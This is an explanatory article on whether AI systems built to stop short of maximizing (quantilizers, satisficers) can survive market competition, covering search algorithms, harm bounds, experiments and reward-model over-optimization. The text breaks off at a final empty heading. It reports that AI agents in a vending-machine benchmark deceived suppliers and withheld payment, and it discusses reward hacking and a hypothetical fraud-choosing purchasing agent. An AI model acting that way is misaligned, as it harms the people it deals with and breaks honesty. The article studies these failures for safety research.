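# The competitive cost of AI systems designed not to optimize fully

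## What a restrained optimizer is, and why competition might remove it

A restrained optimizer is an AI system designed, for safety, to stop short of the highest-scoring option it could find. Designers can rarely write down everything they want, so they give a system a score that covers part of it, and a powerful search for the highest score tends to find options that score well but aren't what the designers want. Limiting the search is one proposed remedy, and researchers have worked out several versions of it, including quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of the options that a trusted source would offer, and aspirations, which set a target and give no reward for exceeding it.

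If one company sells a system that settles for a good plan and its rival sells one that looks for the best plan, customers may buy from the rival. Restraint could then disappear from the market even if every engineer involved thought it wise. Whether that would happen depends first on how much worse restrained systems perform, and then on whether anyone outside the laboratory notices the difference.

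### An agent told to cut costs

A manufacturer that spends $1 million a year on parts might hand the buying to an AI agent and tell it to cut costs. The company judges the agent by the total on its invoices. This total is the *proxy objective*, the measurable score a system is given in place of what its designers want. The *true objective* is what the managers actually want, which also includes parts that work and suppliers who are willing to deal with the company next year.

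Suppose the agent can find three plans. Merging small orders and asking for volume discounts saves $80,000. Moving to a cheaper supplier with looser inspection saves $140,000, but some of the parts will fail. Inventing rival quotes, disputing valid invoices and keeping goods that arrive by mistake saves $220,000, until the suppliers find out. A *maximizer* picks the option with the highest expected score it can find, so it picks the third plan, which is fraud. A *satisficer* accepts any option whose score reaches a set threshold. If the threshold is $75,000, all three plans pass, and the agent takes whichever it finds first.

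The company's real position starts to get worse at some point between the volume discounts and the fraud, even though the savings on paper keep rising. *Over-optimization* means pushing the proxy score past that point.

Recent test results make such fraud more plausible. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI agents, has a model run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and scores it on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three new models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made hiding duplicate shipments a written policy. Deceit alone does not explain which model earned most, since their averages ranged from $9,235 (Opus 5.5) to $14,428 (GPT-6 Sol). The bank balance is also a proxy measured only at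 the end of the year, so permanently losing a supplier shortly before then barely lowers the score.

### Satisficing to save effort

The older reason for accepting "good enough" is that finding the best option can take too much calculation, not that it is dangerous. The economist Herbert Simon, who brought the word *satisfice* into the study of decisions, thought that economists credited people with far more calculation than anyone can do. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he found no evidence that people facing a complicated choice perform the computations that economic theory demands. They would have to list every outcome, attach a value and perhaps a probability to each, and rank them all. Simon proposed a method that needs much less calculation, in which a person sets a threshold, which psychologists call an aspiration level, and looks for an option that meets it.

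One of Simon's examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable and anything above it as satisfactory. Any sensible seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, though both clear the threshold. Simon's answer was that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to take or refuse each before seeing the next. In other cases, extra money beyond a certain point matters so little to the seller that a yes-or-no score is a fair approximation.

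Chess shows how much work this can save. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. By looking only for a move that led to a clearly won position, he could analyze two mid-game positions by examining fewer than 100 lines of play in each. Simon (1953) wrote in the RAND Corporation memorandum that became this paper, under the same title, that the player needs only a "good" move instead of a "best" one. He also had the threshold rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce. That adjustment is sensible for a person with limited time but would be a poor safety device, because a capable system finds satisfactory options easily, and its threshold would keep rising until the system behaved much like a maximizer.

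Computer scientists have a form of satisficing that comes with a guarantee. The standard method for finding the cheapest route or plan is an algorithm named A* ("A star"). It keeps a queue of partial plans and gives each one, *n*, the score

f(n) = g(n) + h(n),

where g(n) is the cost so far and h(n) is an estimate of the cost still to come. At each step it extends the partial plan with the lowest score. As long as h never overestimates, the first complete plan that reaches the front of the queue is the cheapest one there is. The trouble is that A* may have to extend an enormous number of cheap-looking beginnings before it can be sure.

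Weighted A*, which goes back to work by Ira Pohl in 1970, inflates the estimate by a factor w greater than 1:

f(n) = g(n) + w · h(n).

*Anytime Heuristic Search* (Hansen and Zhou, 2011) explains that the inflation makes partial plans close to the goal look more attractive, so the search extends those plans instead of going back to compare different ways to start. The plan it returns costs at most w times the optimum. With w = 1.5 and an optimum of 100, the plan costs at most 150.

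*Error Analysis and Correction for Weighted A*'s Suboptimality (Extended Version)* (Holte, Majadas and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof. Until the search ends, the queue contains some partial plan n that lies on an optimal route and that the search has reached at the lowest possible cost. Its score is g(n) + w · h(n). Since h never overestimates, this score is at most g(n) plus w times the true remaining cost, which is at most w times the sum of g(n) and the true remaining cost. That sum is the optimum, so n scores at most w times the optimum. The algorithm always takes the lowest score in the queue. A finished plan that cost more than w times the optimum would score higher than n, so the search cannot end with it.

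In practice, the plans are usually much better than the guarantee. Holte and colleagues ran weighted A* on 568 planning problems with six ways of estimating the remaining cost. For five of the six, the median plan was optimal at every weight they tried, up to w = 16, and three quarters of the plans cost less than 1.15 times the optimum. The sample makes the method look slightly better than it is, because they kept only the problems that every combination of weight and estimate could solve within half an hour and 8 gigabytes of memory. This excluded about a third of the original problems, presumably the harder ones.

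The time saved can be very large, but it depends on the problem. Shperberg, Morad and colleagues (2025), in *Bidirectional Bounded-Suboptimal Heuristic Search with Consistent Heuristics*, timed the algorithm on 100 standard instances of the 15-puzzle, the game of sliding numbered tiles around a frame. Ordinary A* extended 16 million positions on average and took 59 seconds. With w = 1.5 it extended 320,000 and took 0.8 seconds, and its solutions were 6.3% longer than the optimum. In mazes, where the number of positions grows much more slowly with the size of the problem, the same weight saved almost no time, and both searches took about 47 milliseconds.

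Suppose a company uses weighted A* to plan deliveries. If a driver is waiting, a plan found within a second that costs a few percent more than the best possible one is better than a perfect plan found after a minute. This kind of satisficing helps a system compete, and developers adopt it without prompting.

People also abandon restraint as soon as it stops being useful. Hansen and Zhou start by noting that a search need not stop at the first plan it finds. Their version of the algorithm keeps searching for better plans while time remains, and it reaches the optimum if nobody interrupts it. Restraint that comes from a shortage of time lasts only as long as the shortage, so faster computers weaken it.

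### Stopping short for safety

A safety restraint has to hold even when the system has time and computing power to spare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of advanced AI, has called this property *mild optimization*. A mildly optimizing system does the job well and then stops, and nothing in its design pushes it to keep raising its score. In the purchasing example, the agent could find and carry out the $220,000 plan, but it settles for volume discounts.

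Only this kind of restraint carries a *competitiveness cost*, meaning what a system's maker or user loses against rivals because the system is restrained. On paper, the manufacturer gives up $140,000 a year, the gap between the fraud and the discounts. The real loss is smaller and may well be negative, but a rival's salesperson will quote the $140,000.

Mildness is harder to build than it sounds, and Yudkowsky's discussion mostly covers how simple recipes fail. One recipe is to cap the goal, so that the agent gets full marks for saving $80,000 and nothing extra for saving more. But the agent can never be quite certain of saving $80,000. If it maximizes its expected marks, a 99.99% chance of success beats a 99.9% chance, and it can always do something more to raise that chance, such as signing up ten backup suppliers or threatening the current one.

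A satisficer in the strict sense avoids that particular pressure. The designers tell the agent to accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of saving $80,000. The discounts qualify, but so do the fraud and far more extreme plans, because the threshold sets a minimum score without limiting how the agent reaches it. The agent might even write a second program that hunts for the lowest price by any means, and hand over the purchasing to it. That plan easily meets the threshold, so the rule permits a satisficer to create a maximizer.

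A restrained optimizer therefore needs more than a threshold. It needs a mechanism that keeps extreme plans out even when they pass. Quantilizers are attractive because they make the system unlikely to choose anything its trusted source would hardly ever do. A threshold alone might put a developer at almost no competitive disadvantage, since the system can still pick excellent plans, but it gives little protection for the same reason. The mechanisms that do protect make some high-scoring plans unlikely or unavailable, and a competitor can offer those plans.

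### The argument from competition

The case against restraint as a commercial proposition rests on four premises:

1. Restraint lowers performance on what buyers value.
2. Buyers or funders notice the difference and switch.
3. Unrestrained systems therefore come to dominate.
4. No willing payer and no shared rule offsets the loss.

If all four hold, restraint disappears whatever individual developers would prefer. All four are open to doubt, some more than others.

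A restrained optimizer performs worse on the proxy, but buyers mostly care about the true objective. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) described two ways to make a hard business decision computable. Managers can simplify the problem until a computer can find the exact optimum, or they can keep more of the real world in the model and accept a good enough answer. Simon was thinking of the limits of computers, but the choice looks similar for the purchasing agent, because the lowest invoice total is the exact optimum of a simplified world in which parts never break and suppliers never sue. A system that does not pursue that optimum may serve its buyer better.

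Evidence on the first premise is also easy to misread. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance". Claude Opus 4.8 fixed prices less often than its predecessors and showed none of their other deceptive behavior, and it earned much less. But it also sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty. It did much better when the testers turned its reasoning effort down from the maximum, although still worse than Opus 4.7. These problems are mostly incompetence. Only its weaker negotiating might be a result of honesty. Opus 4.7, which Andon Labs had caught deceiving others, talked suppliers down to about half of what Opus 4.8 accepted. The results do not separate the effect of honesty from that of incompetence.

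Buyers may choose the way Simon's house seller does. A company whose purchasing software already clears its threshold may never run the comparison that would reveal a better product, and a gap of a few percent could go unnoticed for years. But thresholds rise when good options are easy to find, so customers in a market full of strong products come to expect more. The savings from an unrestrained agent also show up on this month's invoices, while the broken parts and lost suppliers come later, so buyers may notice the savings, which are only a proxy for what they want, and switch for a bad reason.

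The third premise brings in *market selection*, the process by which firms or designs that perform better on what is rewarded grow while others shrink. Simon's lecture gives reason to doubt that competition must already have removed every firm that settles for less than the maximum. Simon examined four broad patterns that economists had cited as support for the theory that firms and consumers maximize. Demand falls as prices rise, for instance, but it would do so under many other rules of choice, because a higher price reduces what people can afford. Executives' pay grows with the logarithm of company size, but a customary ratio between a manager's salary and a subordinate's is enough to produce that pattern. Simon concluded that phenomena requiring a theory of maximization "simply have not been observed in aggregate data."

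This weakens the third premise less than one might hope. Data that fit both theories leave open whether satisficers do well against maximizers. Simon's firms also satisficed because they had no means of doing better, and neither did their rivals. A company with a restrained AI system would face competitors that have the means to do better and use them.

A restrained system might still survive if someone covered the loss or a rule imposed it on everyone. Researchers call any extra cost of making an AI system aligned an *alignment tax*. An insurer might cover part of it by charging lower premiums, or a cautious customer by paying a higher price. A rule that bound all sellers would remove the advantage of selling an unrestrained system, provided that inspectors could tell which systems were restrained. Existing rules cover only part of the purchasing agent example. The law forbids the $220,000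 plan, so no honest rival can advertise it. But no law stops a company from buying cheaper parts after a looser inspection, and for that plan the restrained agent's maker has to find a customer who will forgo $60,000 a year.

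## How much performance restraint gives up

The $60,000 gap in the purchasing example is invented, but one can calculate such a gap for a kind of restrained optimizer called a quantilizer, using how selective the system is and how much the available plans differ in quality. Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in 2015 while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety.

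### How a quantilizer chooses

The designers supply a score, a fraction q and a *base distribution*, a trusted source of options such as a model of what people would do. The quantilizer ranks the source's options by score and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the source's total probability. It then picks one at random, in proportion to how often the source would produce it. With q = 1 it just imitates the source. As q shrinks toward zero it becomes a maximizer limited to things the source might have done.

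Suppose the manufacturer's agent has learned to imitate purchasing managers. Of every 10,000 plans these managers come up with, 9,499 rely on negotiation, 500 switch to the supplier with looser inspection, and one is the fraud. With q = 0.01, the agent keeps the 100 plans with the largest savings and picks one at random. Those 100 are the fraud and 99 of the supplier switches, so the agent has a 1% chance of committing the fraud, whereas a maximizer would commit it every time.

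The other 99% of the time, the agent buys the badly inspected parts. A quantilizer keeps very rare behavior fairly rare, but one manager in twenty would switch suppliers, which is common enough that a quantilizer this selective almost always switches too. It then gives up none of the $60,000 and does nothing to protect the company from faulty parts. With q = 0.5, it would switch only about one time in ten and give up most of the $60,000.

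MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, suggests that a satisficer might build a maximizer to do its job, but a quantilizer would not if that step were bizarre under its base distribution. This holds for an agent that imitates purchasing managers, who do not write optimization software, but the step may be ordinary for one that imitates programmers. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its restraint when it improves itself or builds another agent.

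### What the guarantee covers

Let γ(a) be the probability that the base distribution produces option a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The quantilizer throws away everything below the top fraction q and scales up what remains, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again. The scaling factor is 1/q, so for every option

Q(a) ≤ γ(a) / q.

Now let c(a) be the harm an option does that its score leaves out, and assume that this is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the options gives

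expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base distribution.

The quantilizer does at most 10 times as much harm on average as its source when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times as much when q = 0.01. If the fraud costs the manufacturer $1 million, it adds $100 to the average harm of the managers' plans and at most $10,000 to that of a quantilizer with q = 0.01. The agent above reaches that limit because it has a 1% chance of choosing fraud.

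The calculation can be done without knowing which options are harmful, but someone has to know that the source distribution is safe on average. *Embedded Agency* leaves open where such a distribution would come from and how to estimate its error. Inspecting samples is not enough, because it can miss rare plans that do great damage. If one manager in a million would try a plan that does $1 billion of damage, that plan adds $1,000 to the average harm. A check of 10,000 plans would miss it 99% of the time, and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could increase that $1,000 of expected harm to $100,000.

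The assumption that hidden harm is never negative also matters, because it rules out hidden benefits. Suppose half of the managers' plans do $10,000 of harm that the score misses, and the other half bring $10,000 of benefit that it misses, such as goodwill from suppliers. The average hidden harm is zero, so Taylor's bound for a quantilizer with q = 0.5 would be twice zero, which is still zero. But if the harmful plans all score higher, the quantilizer picks only those and does $10,000 of hidden harm every time. Ryan Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, extended the bound to hidden benefits that have an upper limit, and the extended bound gives exactly this $10,000. If neither the benefits nor the harms have a limit, only imitation (q = 1) has any guarantee.

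Carey also worked out the case in which hidden harm has a limit and hidden benefit does not. In that case, the best guarantee comes from either full maximization or plain imitation, depending on the numbers, and never from anything in between. A company whose losses end at bankruptcy is roughly in that position, even when the damage to other people has no limit.

When Taylor's assumptions hold, no designer with the same information can do better than a quantilizer. If a system makes an option t times as likely as it is under the base distribution, the system risks t times the base distribution's average harm, because all of the harm might lie in that one option. A designer who accepts at most t times the harm therefore can't make any option more than t times as likely. To get the highest average score within that limit, the designer makes the best-scoring options t times as likely until their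 probabilities add up to 1, which happens at the top 1/t of the base distribution. The result is a quantilizer with q = 1/t. In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor reached the same design by treating the score as an estimate that is accurate on average over the base distribution and preparing for the worst error consistent with that.

So a rival that wants to sell a higher-scoring system must either learn more about where the harm lies or sell the system without an equally strong guarantee.

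The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many choices in a row. MIRI warns that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. An agent that quantilizes each of ten decisions with q = 0.1 can make a sequence of choices up to 10<sup>10</sup> times as likely as its source would. To limit that factor to 10 while still choosing one step at a time, it would have to keep the top 79% of options at every step, which is hardly any selection. An agent that can foresee all ten steps can quantilize complete plans instead, but an agent that can't foresee them gives up far more performance on long tasks than on short ones.

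### Why the cost depends on the tail

The loss can be measured as the difference in performance between a quantilizer that uses the top 1% of plans and one that uses the top one in a million, which is close to a maximizer on the same source. That difference depends on how quality varies among the plans, as three textbook distributions show.

| How quality varies | Average plan | Average of the top 1% | Average of the top one in a million |
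|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.995 | 0.9999995 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 0 | 2.67 | 4.95 |
| Pareto, with exponent 2 and minimum 1 | 2 | 20 | 2,000 |

In the uniform case, the top fraction q runs from 1 − q to 1, so its average is 1 − q/2. When q is 1%, restraint lowers average performance by about 0.5%, which few customers would notice.

For a normal distribution, the average of the top fraction q, in standard deviations above the mean, equals the height of the standard bell curve at the cut-off divided by q. The cut-offs for the two systems are 2.33 and 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, which gives averages of 2.67 and 4.95. The difference in money depends on how much the plans' savings vary. If plans save $50,000 on average with a standard deviation of $1,000, the restrained system saves about $52,700 and the other about $55,000,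 a difference of 4%. With a standard deviation of $10,000, they save about $76,700 and $99,500, a difference of 23%.

The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, so a few plans are far better than the rest. With exponent 2, the share of plans better than x is 1/x<sup>2</sup>, so the cut-off for the top fraction q is 1/√q. The average above any cut-off is twice the cut-off. The restrained system therefore averages 20 and its rival 2,000, so restraint gives up 99% of the value, a loss any buyer would notice.

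The gains from cutting costs are limited, since the manufacturer can save at most the $1 million it spends on parts. Searching for a new drug or choosing start-ups to invest in is closer to the Pareto case, because one success can outweigh everything else. A developer could probably sell a restrained purchasing agent more easily than one designed to invent things.

Moving from the top 1% to the top one in a million also raises the limit on harm ten-thousandfold, from 100 times the source's average to a million times. Quality rises by half a percent in the uniform case and a hundredfold in the Pareto case, so the temptation to accept more risk is strongest when the tail is heavy. *Embedded Agency* describes the accepted risk level, which sets q, as a knob that seems to improve performance as the risk goes up, until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

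These figures treat the score as accurate. If the high scores are partly errors, the rival's lead shrinks or reverses, a problem called over-optimization. But the figures also leave out every plan that the trusted source would never produce. A maximizer that searches outside human habits can find such plans, while a quantilizer cannot, however small its q.

### The computing bill

A quantilizer can also be less competitive because it needs more computation, and Adam Jermyn argued in *Quantilizers and Generative Models* that this makes the design a poor use of compute. Jermyn starts from the most natural way to build one, which is to train a language model on human writing and prompt it with a description of a good and capable person who wants to accomplish the task. The model's answers serve as the base distribution. The developer draws about 1/q answers, scores them and returns the best.

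Jermyn measures this selection in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Keeping the top fraction q gives log<sub>2</sub>(1/q) bits. Generating a hundred answers gives 6.6 bits and generating a million gives 20, so the developer pays 10,000 times as much for three times as many bits. Jermyn concludes that spending the money on a larger model trained for longer would probably give more capability.

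The arithmetic is right, but the value of a bit of selection depends on how answer quality is distributed. In the uniform case, the 13 extra bits add half a percent to quality, so buyers would hardly want them from any system. In the Pareto case, average quality grows with the square root of the number of answers, so four times the computing doubles it. A larger model might still be the better purchase, but Jermyn offers no measurements, and the better choice surely varies with the task. A rival that draws answers and picks the best needs as much computing as the quantilizer, and more if it searches harder. The quantilizer is at a disadvantage mainly against a system already trained toward high scores, since that system needs only one answer per question.

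*Best-of-N*, which draws N answers and returns the best, only approximates a quantilizer. A comment under *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introductory post, describes a more exact method, in which the developer samples to find the score at the edge of the top fraction q, then keeps drawing until an answer beats it. That also takes 1/q draws on average. The commenter considers best-of-N simpler and almost as good, and the averages for the three distributions support this. Best-of-100 averages 0.990 in the uniform case, against 0.995 for the quantilizer with q = 0.01. The figures are 2.51 against 2.67 standard deviations in the normal case and 17.7 against 20 in the Pareto case. Best-of-100 also has the same limit on harm, because an answer must appear among the 100 draws to be returned, and the chance of that is at most 100 times its chance in a single draw.

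Several people have suggested ways to reduce the computation required. One reply to Jermyn proposed training a student model on the filtered answers. Drawing 100 answers to each of 10,000 training questions takes a million generations. A product that draws 100 answers to every customer question reaches that total after 10,000 questions, whereas the student answers each new question with a single generation. Beyond that point, the student saves computation, not counting its training. The suggestion was conditional on someone solving the safety problem first. That condition is reasonable because the bound applies to the exact quantilizer, and a student only approximates it. Each repetition of the process also raises the limit on harm. With q = 0.1, the result may do up to 100 times as much harm as the original source after two rounds, and up to 100,000 times as much after five.

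Another commenter described a more efficient method for training data that come with scores, such as records of people playing a video game. A model trained on such data can directly generate actions for a score in the top 5%, so no one has to draw and discard twenty attempts. Language models learn mostly from text without scores, so the developer would first have to produce scored data. The commenter also proposed feeding the model's own outputs back into it, so that what it generates as a good performance slowly improves, but did not know whether this would be any safer. Jermyn was not much reassured that the change would be gradual, since a continuous path could lead from an average human to a very dangerous model.

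The computing objection is much weaker for small problems that designers can write down in full. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm for quantilizing a whole series of decisions in an environment with a finite number of states. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, so quantilizing is "not qualitatively harder than ordinary optimization." However, the method relies on an independence assumption about the hidden costs, and few commercial tasks come with a complete list of states.

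Jermyn's other objection is that a quantilizer adds little to the model it draws from, because whatever makes it more powerful than that model also makes it more dangerous. If the model imitates good people, a single answer from it is about as safe as an answer from a good person, but it is also about as unlikely to solve a hard problem in quantum chemistry. Asking for more capable people, or drawing more answers and keeping the best, makes it more likely that the chosen answer comes from the model imitating something else. Among a very large number of answers, one might come from the model imitating a deceptive AI that pretends to be a brilliant and kindly biologist.

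The reply was that Jermyn had picked the wrong comparison. Quantilizers are supposed to be safer than systems not built on imitation, in cases where the training data are safe and the task needs only light filtering. If the alternative is an agent that searches freely for the highest score, a quantilizer can be worth having even if it is weaker than a bigger imitator. This is a sound answer on safety, but much of the commercial point still stands. Customers who need only light filtering get most of the benefit from the plain model, while heavy filtering removes most of the quantilizer's guarantee. That leaves a middle range of tasks where good answers are uncommon but not extremely rare.

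Taylor's bound requires the hidden cost to be small only on average, so a single action can do any amount of harm if the source takes it rarely enough. The hidden benefit does need an upper limit. A different comment held that the guarantee disappears unless each action's hidden cost has an upper limit, which is more than the bound requires. Jermyn answered that useful bounds on the cost probably do not exist, and that remains a fair worry about the average.

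### Experiments with games and simulated robots

Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, each with a proxy objective that differed from the true one. In *Mountain Car*, a car in a valley was meant to reach the finish line quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right. In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot was meant to move forward and stay upright, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward. In *Video Pinball*, the proxy was the game's score. Players can raise that score by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table indefinitely, which Carey assumed the designer did not want.

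The base distributions came from human play. Carey played Mountain Car 901 times, Carey and a student volunteer produced 3,835 attempts at Hopper in about four hours, and 380 games of pinball came from an existing collection. For each value of q (0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01), Carey kept the attempts with the best proxy scores and trained a neural network to imitate them. Carey compared these quantilizers with a network that imitated all the attempts and a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy. Each quantilizer's result covers five training runs.

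The quantilizers beat the maximizer on the true objective in all three environments. The maximizer trapped the ball in pinball, leaned forward and fell over in Hopper, and kept the car on the right-hand hill instead of driving it to the finish.

The quantilizers did much less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 was substantially better than the imitator, but the less selective ones were not. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Video Pinball had been the most promising case in theory, because the hidden effects of an action in that game can only be harmful, as Taylor's guarantee requires.

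A shortage of data may be part of the explanation. The top 1% of 3,835 Hopper attempts is 38 attempts, but the top 1% of 380 pinball games is only about four, very few for a network to learn a video game from. The proxy score rose as q fell in Mountain Car and Hopper but showed no clear trend in pinball, so the pinball networks were apparently not reproducing the better games they were trained on. A quantilizer that learns from recordings discards most of its training data, which further reduces its performance when good demonstrations are scarce.

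The experiments give little evidence about how a quantilizer would fare against a maximizer with a decent proxy, because leaning forward is such a bad measure of walking that almost any restraint would have helped. They do show that a restrained product must also compete with plain imitation. If imitation works about as well, the developer can skip the scoring and selection.

Carey's post *When to use quantilization*, from the same year, lists the conditions that make quantilization worth using. It has to be enough to outperform the human demonstrators by a small factor. The score and the demonstrations must together capture everything important, and the system must not crowd out rare, enormous benefits that nobody has measured. The score must also rise steeply enough among fairly common actions to make departing from imitation worthwhile. Carey thought it an open question whether any realistic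 and important task meets all these conditions.

A more favorable result concerns agents whose reward readings are sometimes false. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) analyzed a quantilizing agent, which explores until it has visited every state of its environment, then settles in a random state from among those whose observed reward reaches a threshold. If 200 states reach the threshold and 10 of them show a false reward, the agent has a 95% chance of settling in a good state. A maximizer goes to the state with the highest observed reward, which may well be false. They proved that the quantilizing agent's average shortfall gets close to zero when only a small fraction of states are corrupt, while an ordinary reinforcement learning agent can lose almost everything under the same conditions. They also showed that some simpler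 ways of adding randomness, such as occasionally taking a random action, offer no comparable bound.

### Experiments with language models

Recent work on language models mostly tests methods closely related to the quantilizer. In *soft best-of-N*, the system draws N answers and picks one at random, with odds that rise exponentially with the score. A parameter, often written β, sets how steeply they rise. At β = 0 each of the N answers is equally likely to be picked, and at very large β the method becomes ordinary best-of-N. Since the chosen answer is one of N draws, no answer can become more than N times as likely as it was in the original model.

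*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) provides the clearest numbers. Vision-language-action models control robots using images and written instructions. Without any selection, the model completed its task safely 43.8% of the time. With N = 75 and well-chosen values of β, that rate rose by about 8 to 9 percentage points. At β = 0.5, where the choice among the 75 candidates is close to random, most of that gain disappeared. A developer who overdoes the restraint must therefore generate 75 candidates for little more than the performance of one. No single β was best for both safe completion and safety violations under every type of scoring error, and the benefit of soft selection was modest, according to the paper.

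Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, offer a way to find the right selection strength. They proved that, for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N, true quality can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger, so a developer has at most one peak to look for. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the peak using outputs that have both proxy and true scores. In their experiments, this kind of tuning significantly outperformed standard best-of-N and needed very little extra computing. The main expense is likely to be the true scores, because somebody has to properly judge at least a sample of the outputs.

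Other researchers try to avoid the quantilizer's trade-off by learning where the score is wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) introduces a method that penalizes straying too far from the original model by accepting some of the model's answers and rejecting others. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers that look unusual for the model before picking the best, and tests this on mathematics and reasoning problems. If the penalty is small for typical answers and large for unusual ones, a good typical answer keeps nearly its full score, and the restraint gives up almost no performance. It gives up more when the best answer is itself unusual, as it tends to be in the heavy-tailed case.

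Developers can also repair the score. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) studies an automated judge that agrees with the true reward on a model's typical outputs but overrates a few rare ones, the kind of error that the quantilizer's bound allows for. Its remedy, *envelope sampling*, chooses outputs for labeling so that the rare ones are included. In tests on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy, the model still exploited the judge after it was corrected with the model's ordinary outputs, but did so less when envelope samples were used instead. A developer with a judge repaired this way can select more strongly for high scores at the same level of risk, and so gives up less performance.

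## When stopping short improves results

The rival's lead of $22,800 in the example with normally distributed savings depends on accurate forecasts. If over-optimization leaves the rival behind instead, restraint no longer lowers performance on what buyers value, so the first premise of the argument from competition fails.

### How a high score goes wrong

Some of the damage is ordinary forecasting error. Suppose the plans' real savings have an average of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $10,000, and the agent's forecasts miss by a random amount with the same standard deviation. A plan with a forecast of $90,000 is probably good, but the agent has probably overestimated it too. If savings and errors both follow normal distributions, the plan's expected real savings are

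average + (forecast − average) × V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of real savings and E is the variance of the errors. Here V equals E, so the expected figure is $70,000. Khalaf and colleagues liken the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most.

Errors like these don't make restraint pay. Real savings still rise with the forecast, only more slowly, so the rival stays ahead. Its lead falls from $22,800 to about $16,100. (It doesn't halve, because the errors also spread the forecasts more widely.)

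Further search makes results worse only if very large scoring errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, or if the score stops tracking quality at high scores. A chatbot's longer answers are often better, so a scoring model that learns from typical answers may learn to reward length. A chatbot optimized for this score keeps making its answers longer after the extra length has stopped helping.

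### The 2022 experiments

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) provides the standard measurements of this effect. The experiments, done at OpenAI, used language models of the GPT-3 generation, so the results are dated, but later researchers still use the method.

Human judgments are expensive, and tracing a whole curve takes a great many of them, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large *reward model*, a network that scores answers by how much people would like them. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and its score counted as the true objective. They had it judge 100,000 pairs of answers, held back a tenth of the judgments for testing, and trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the rest. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues then optimized a language model against a proxy and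 checked the results with the gold model.

They optimized in two ways. One was best-of-n, and the other was reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. To measure how hard each method had pushed, they used the *KL divergence* from the starting model. This is the average, over the optimized model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n it is about

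log n − (n − 1)/n,

and for a quantilizer it is exactly log(1/q), because every option that survives the cut becomes 1/q times as likely. Gao and colleagues plotted their results against its square root, d. On this scale, best-of-100 is at d = 1.9 and a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at d = 2.1.

For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

true gain = d(a − bd).

The number a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b describes how fast the proxy's failures cancel the improvement. The gain, measured in standard deviations of the gold score, peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b).

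With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, the peak is 2.5 at d = 5. Stopping at d = 4 gives 2.4, and going on to d = 10 gives zero, which is no better than the starting model. A best-of-n system would need about 24 million answers per question to reach d = 4 and about 200 billion to reach d = 5, so only training could push a model that far. With a worse proxy, say b = 0.2, the peak falls to 1.25 at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers per question.

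Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers per question. It then accurately predicted new results for up to 60,000 answers (d = 3.2), which makes it more convincing than a formula fitted to all the data afterward.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(a − b log d). It moved the model much further from its starting point for the same improvement, so a limit on d that suits best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning too early. Adding a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from its starting point, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training sooner.

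Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy reward models allowed more optimization before quality fell, which gives an advantage to developers with better reward models. A larger language model didn't have this advantage. The 6-billion-parameter model started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but both peaked at almost the same distance from their starting points. This suggests that a rival can't avoid over-optimization just by building a bigger language model, although two sizes are thin evidence for a trend.

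"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, since normally distributed errors would have left the score rising. The researchers did not expect their models to manipulate the proxy on purpose, because the models weren't capable enough, and they warned that the curves might not hold for models that were. Today's agents are much more capable, as those that deceived suppliers while running simulated vending businesses suggest, so the warning now applies.

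### What later work confirmed and changed

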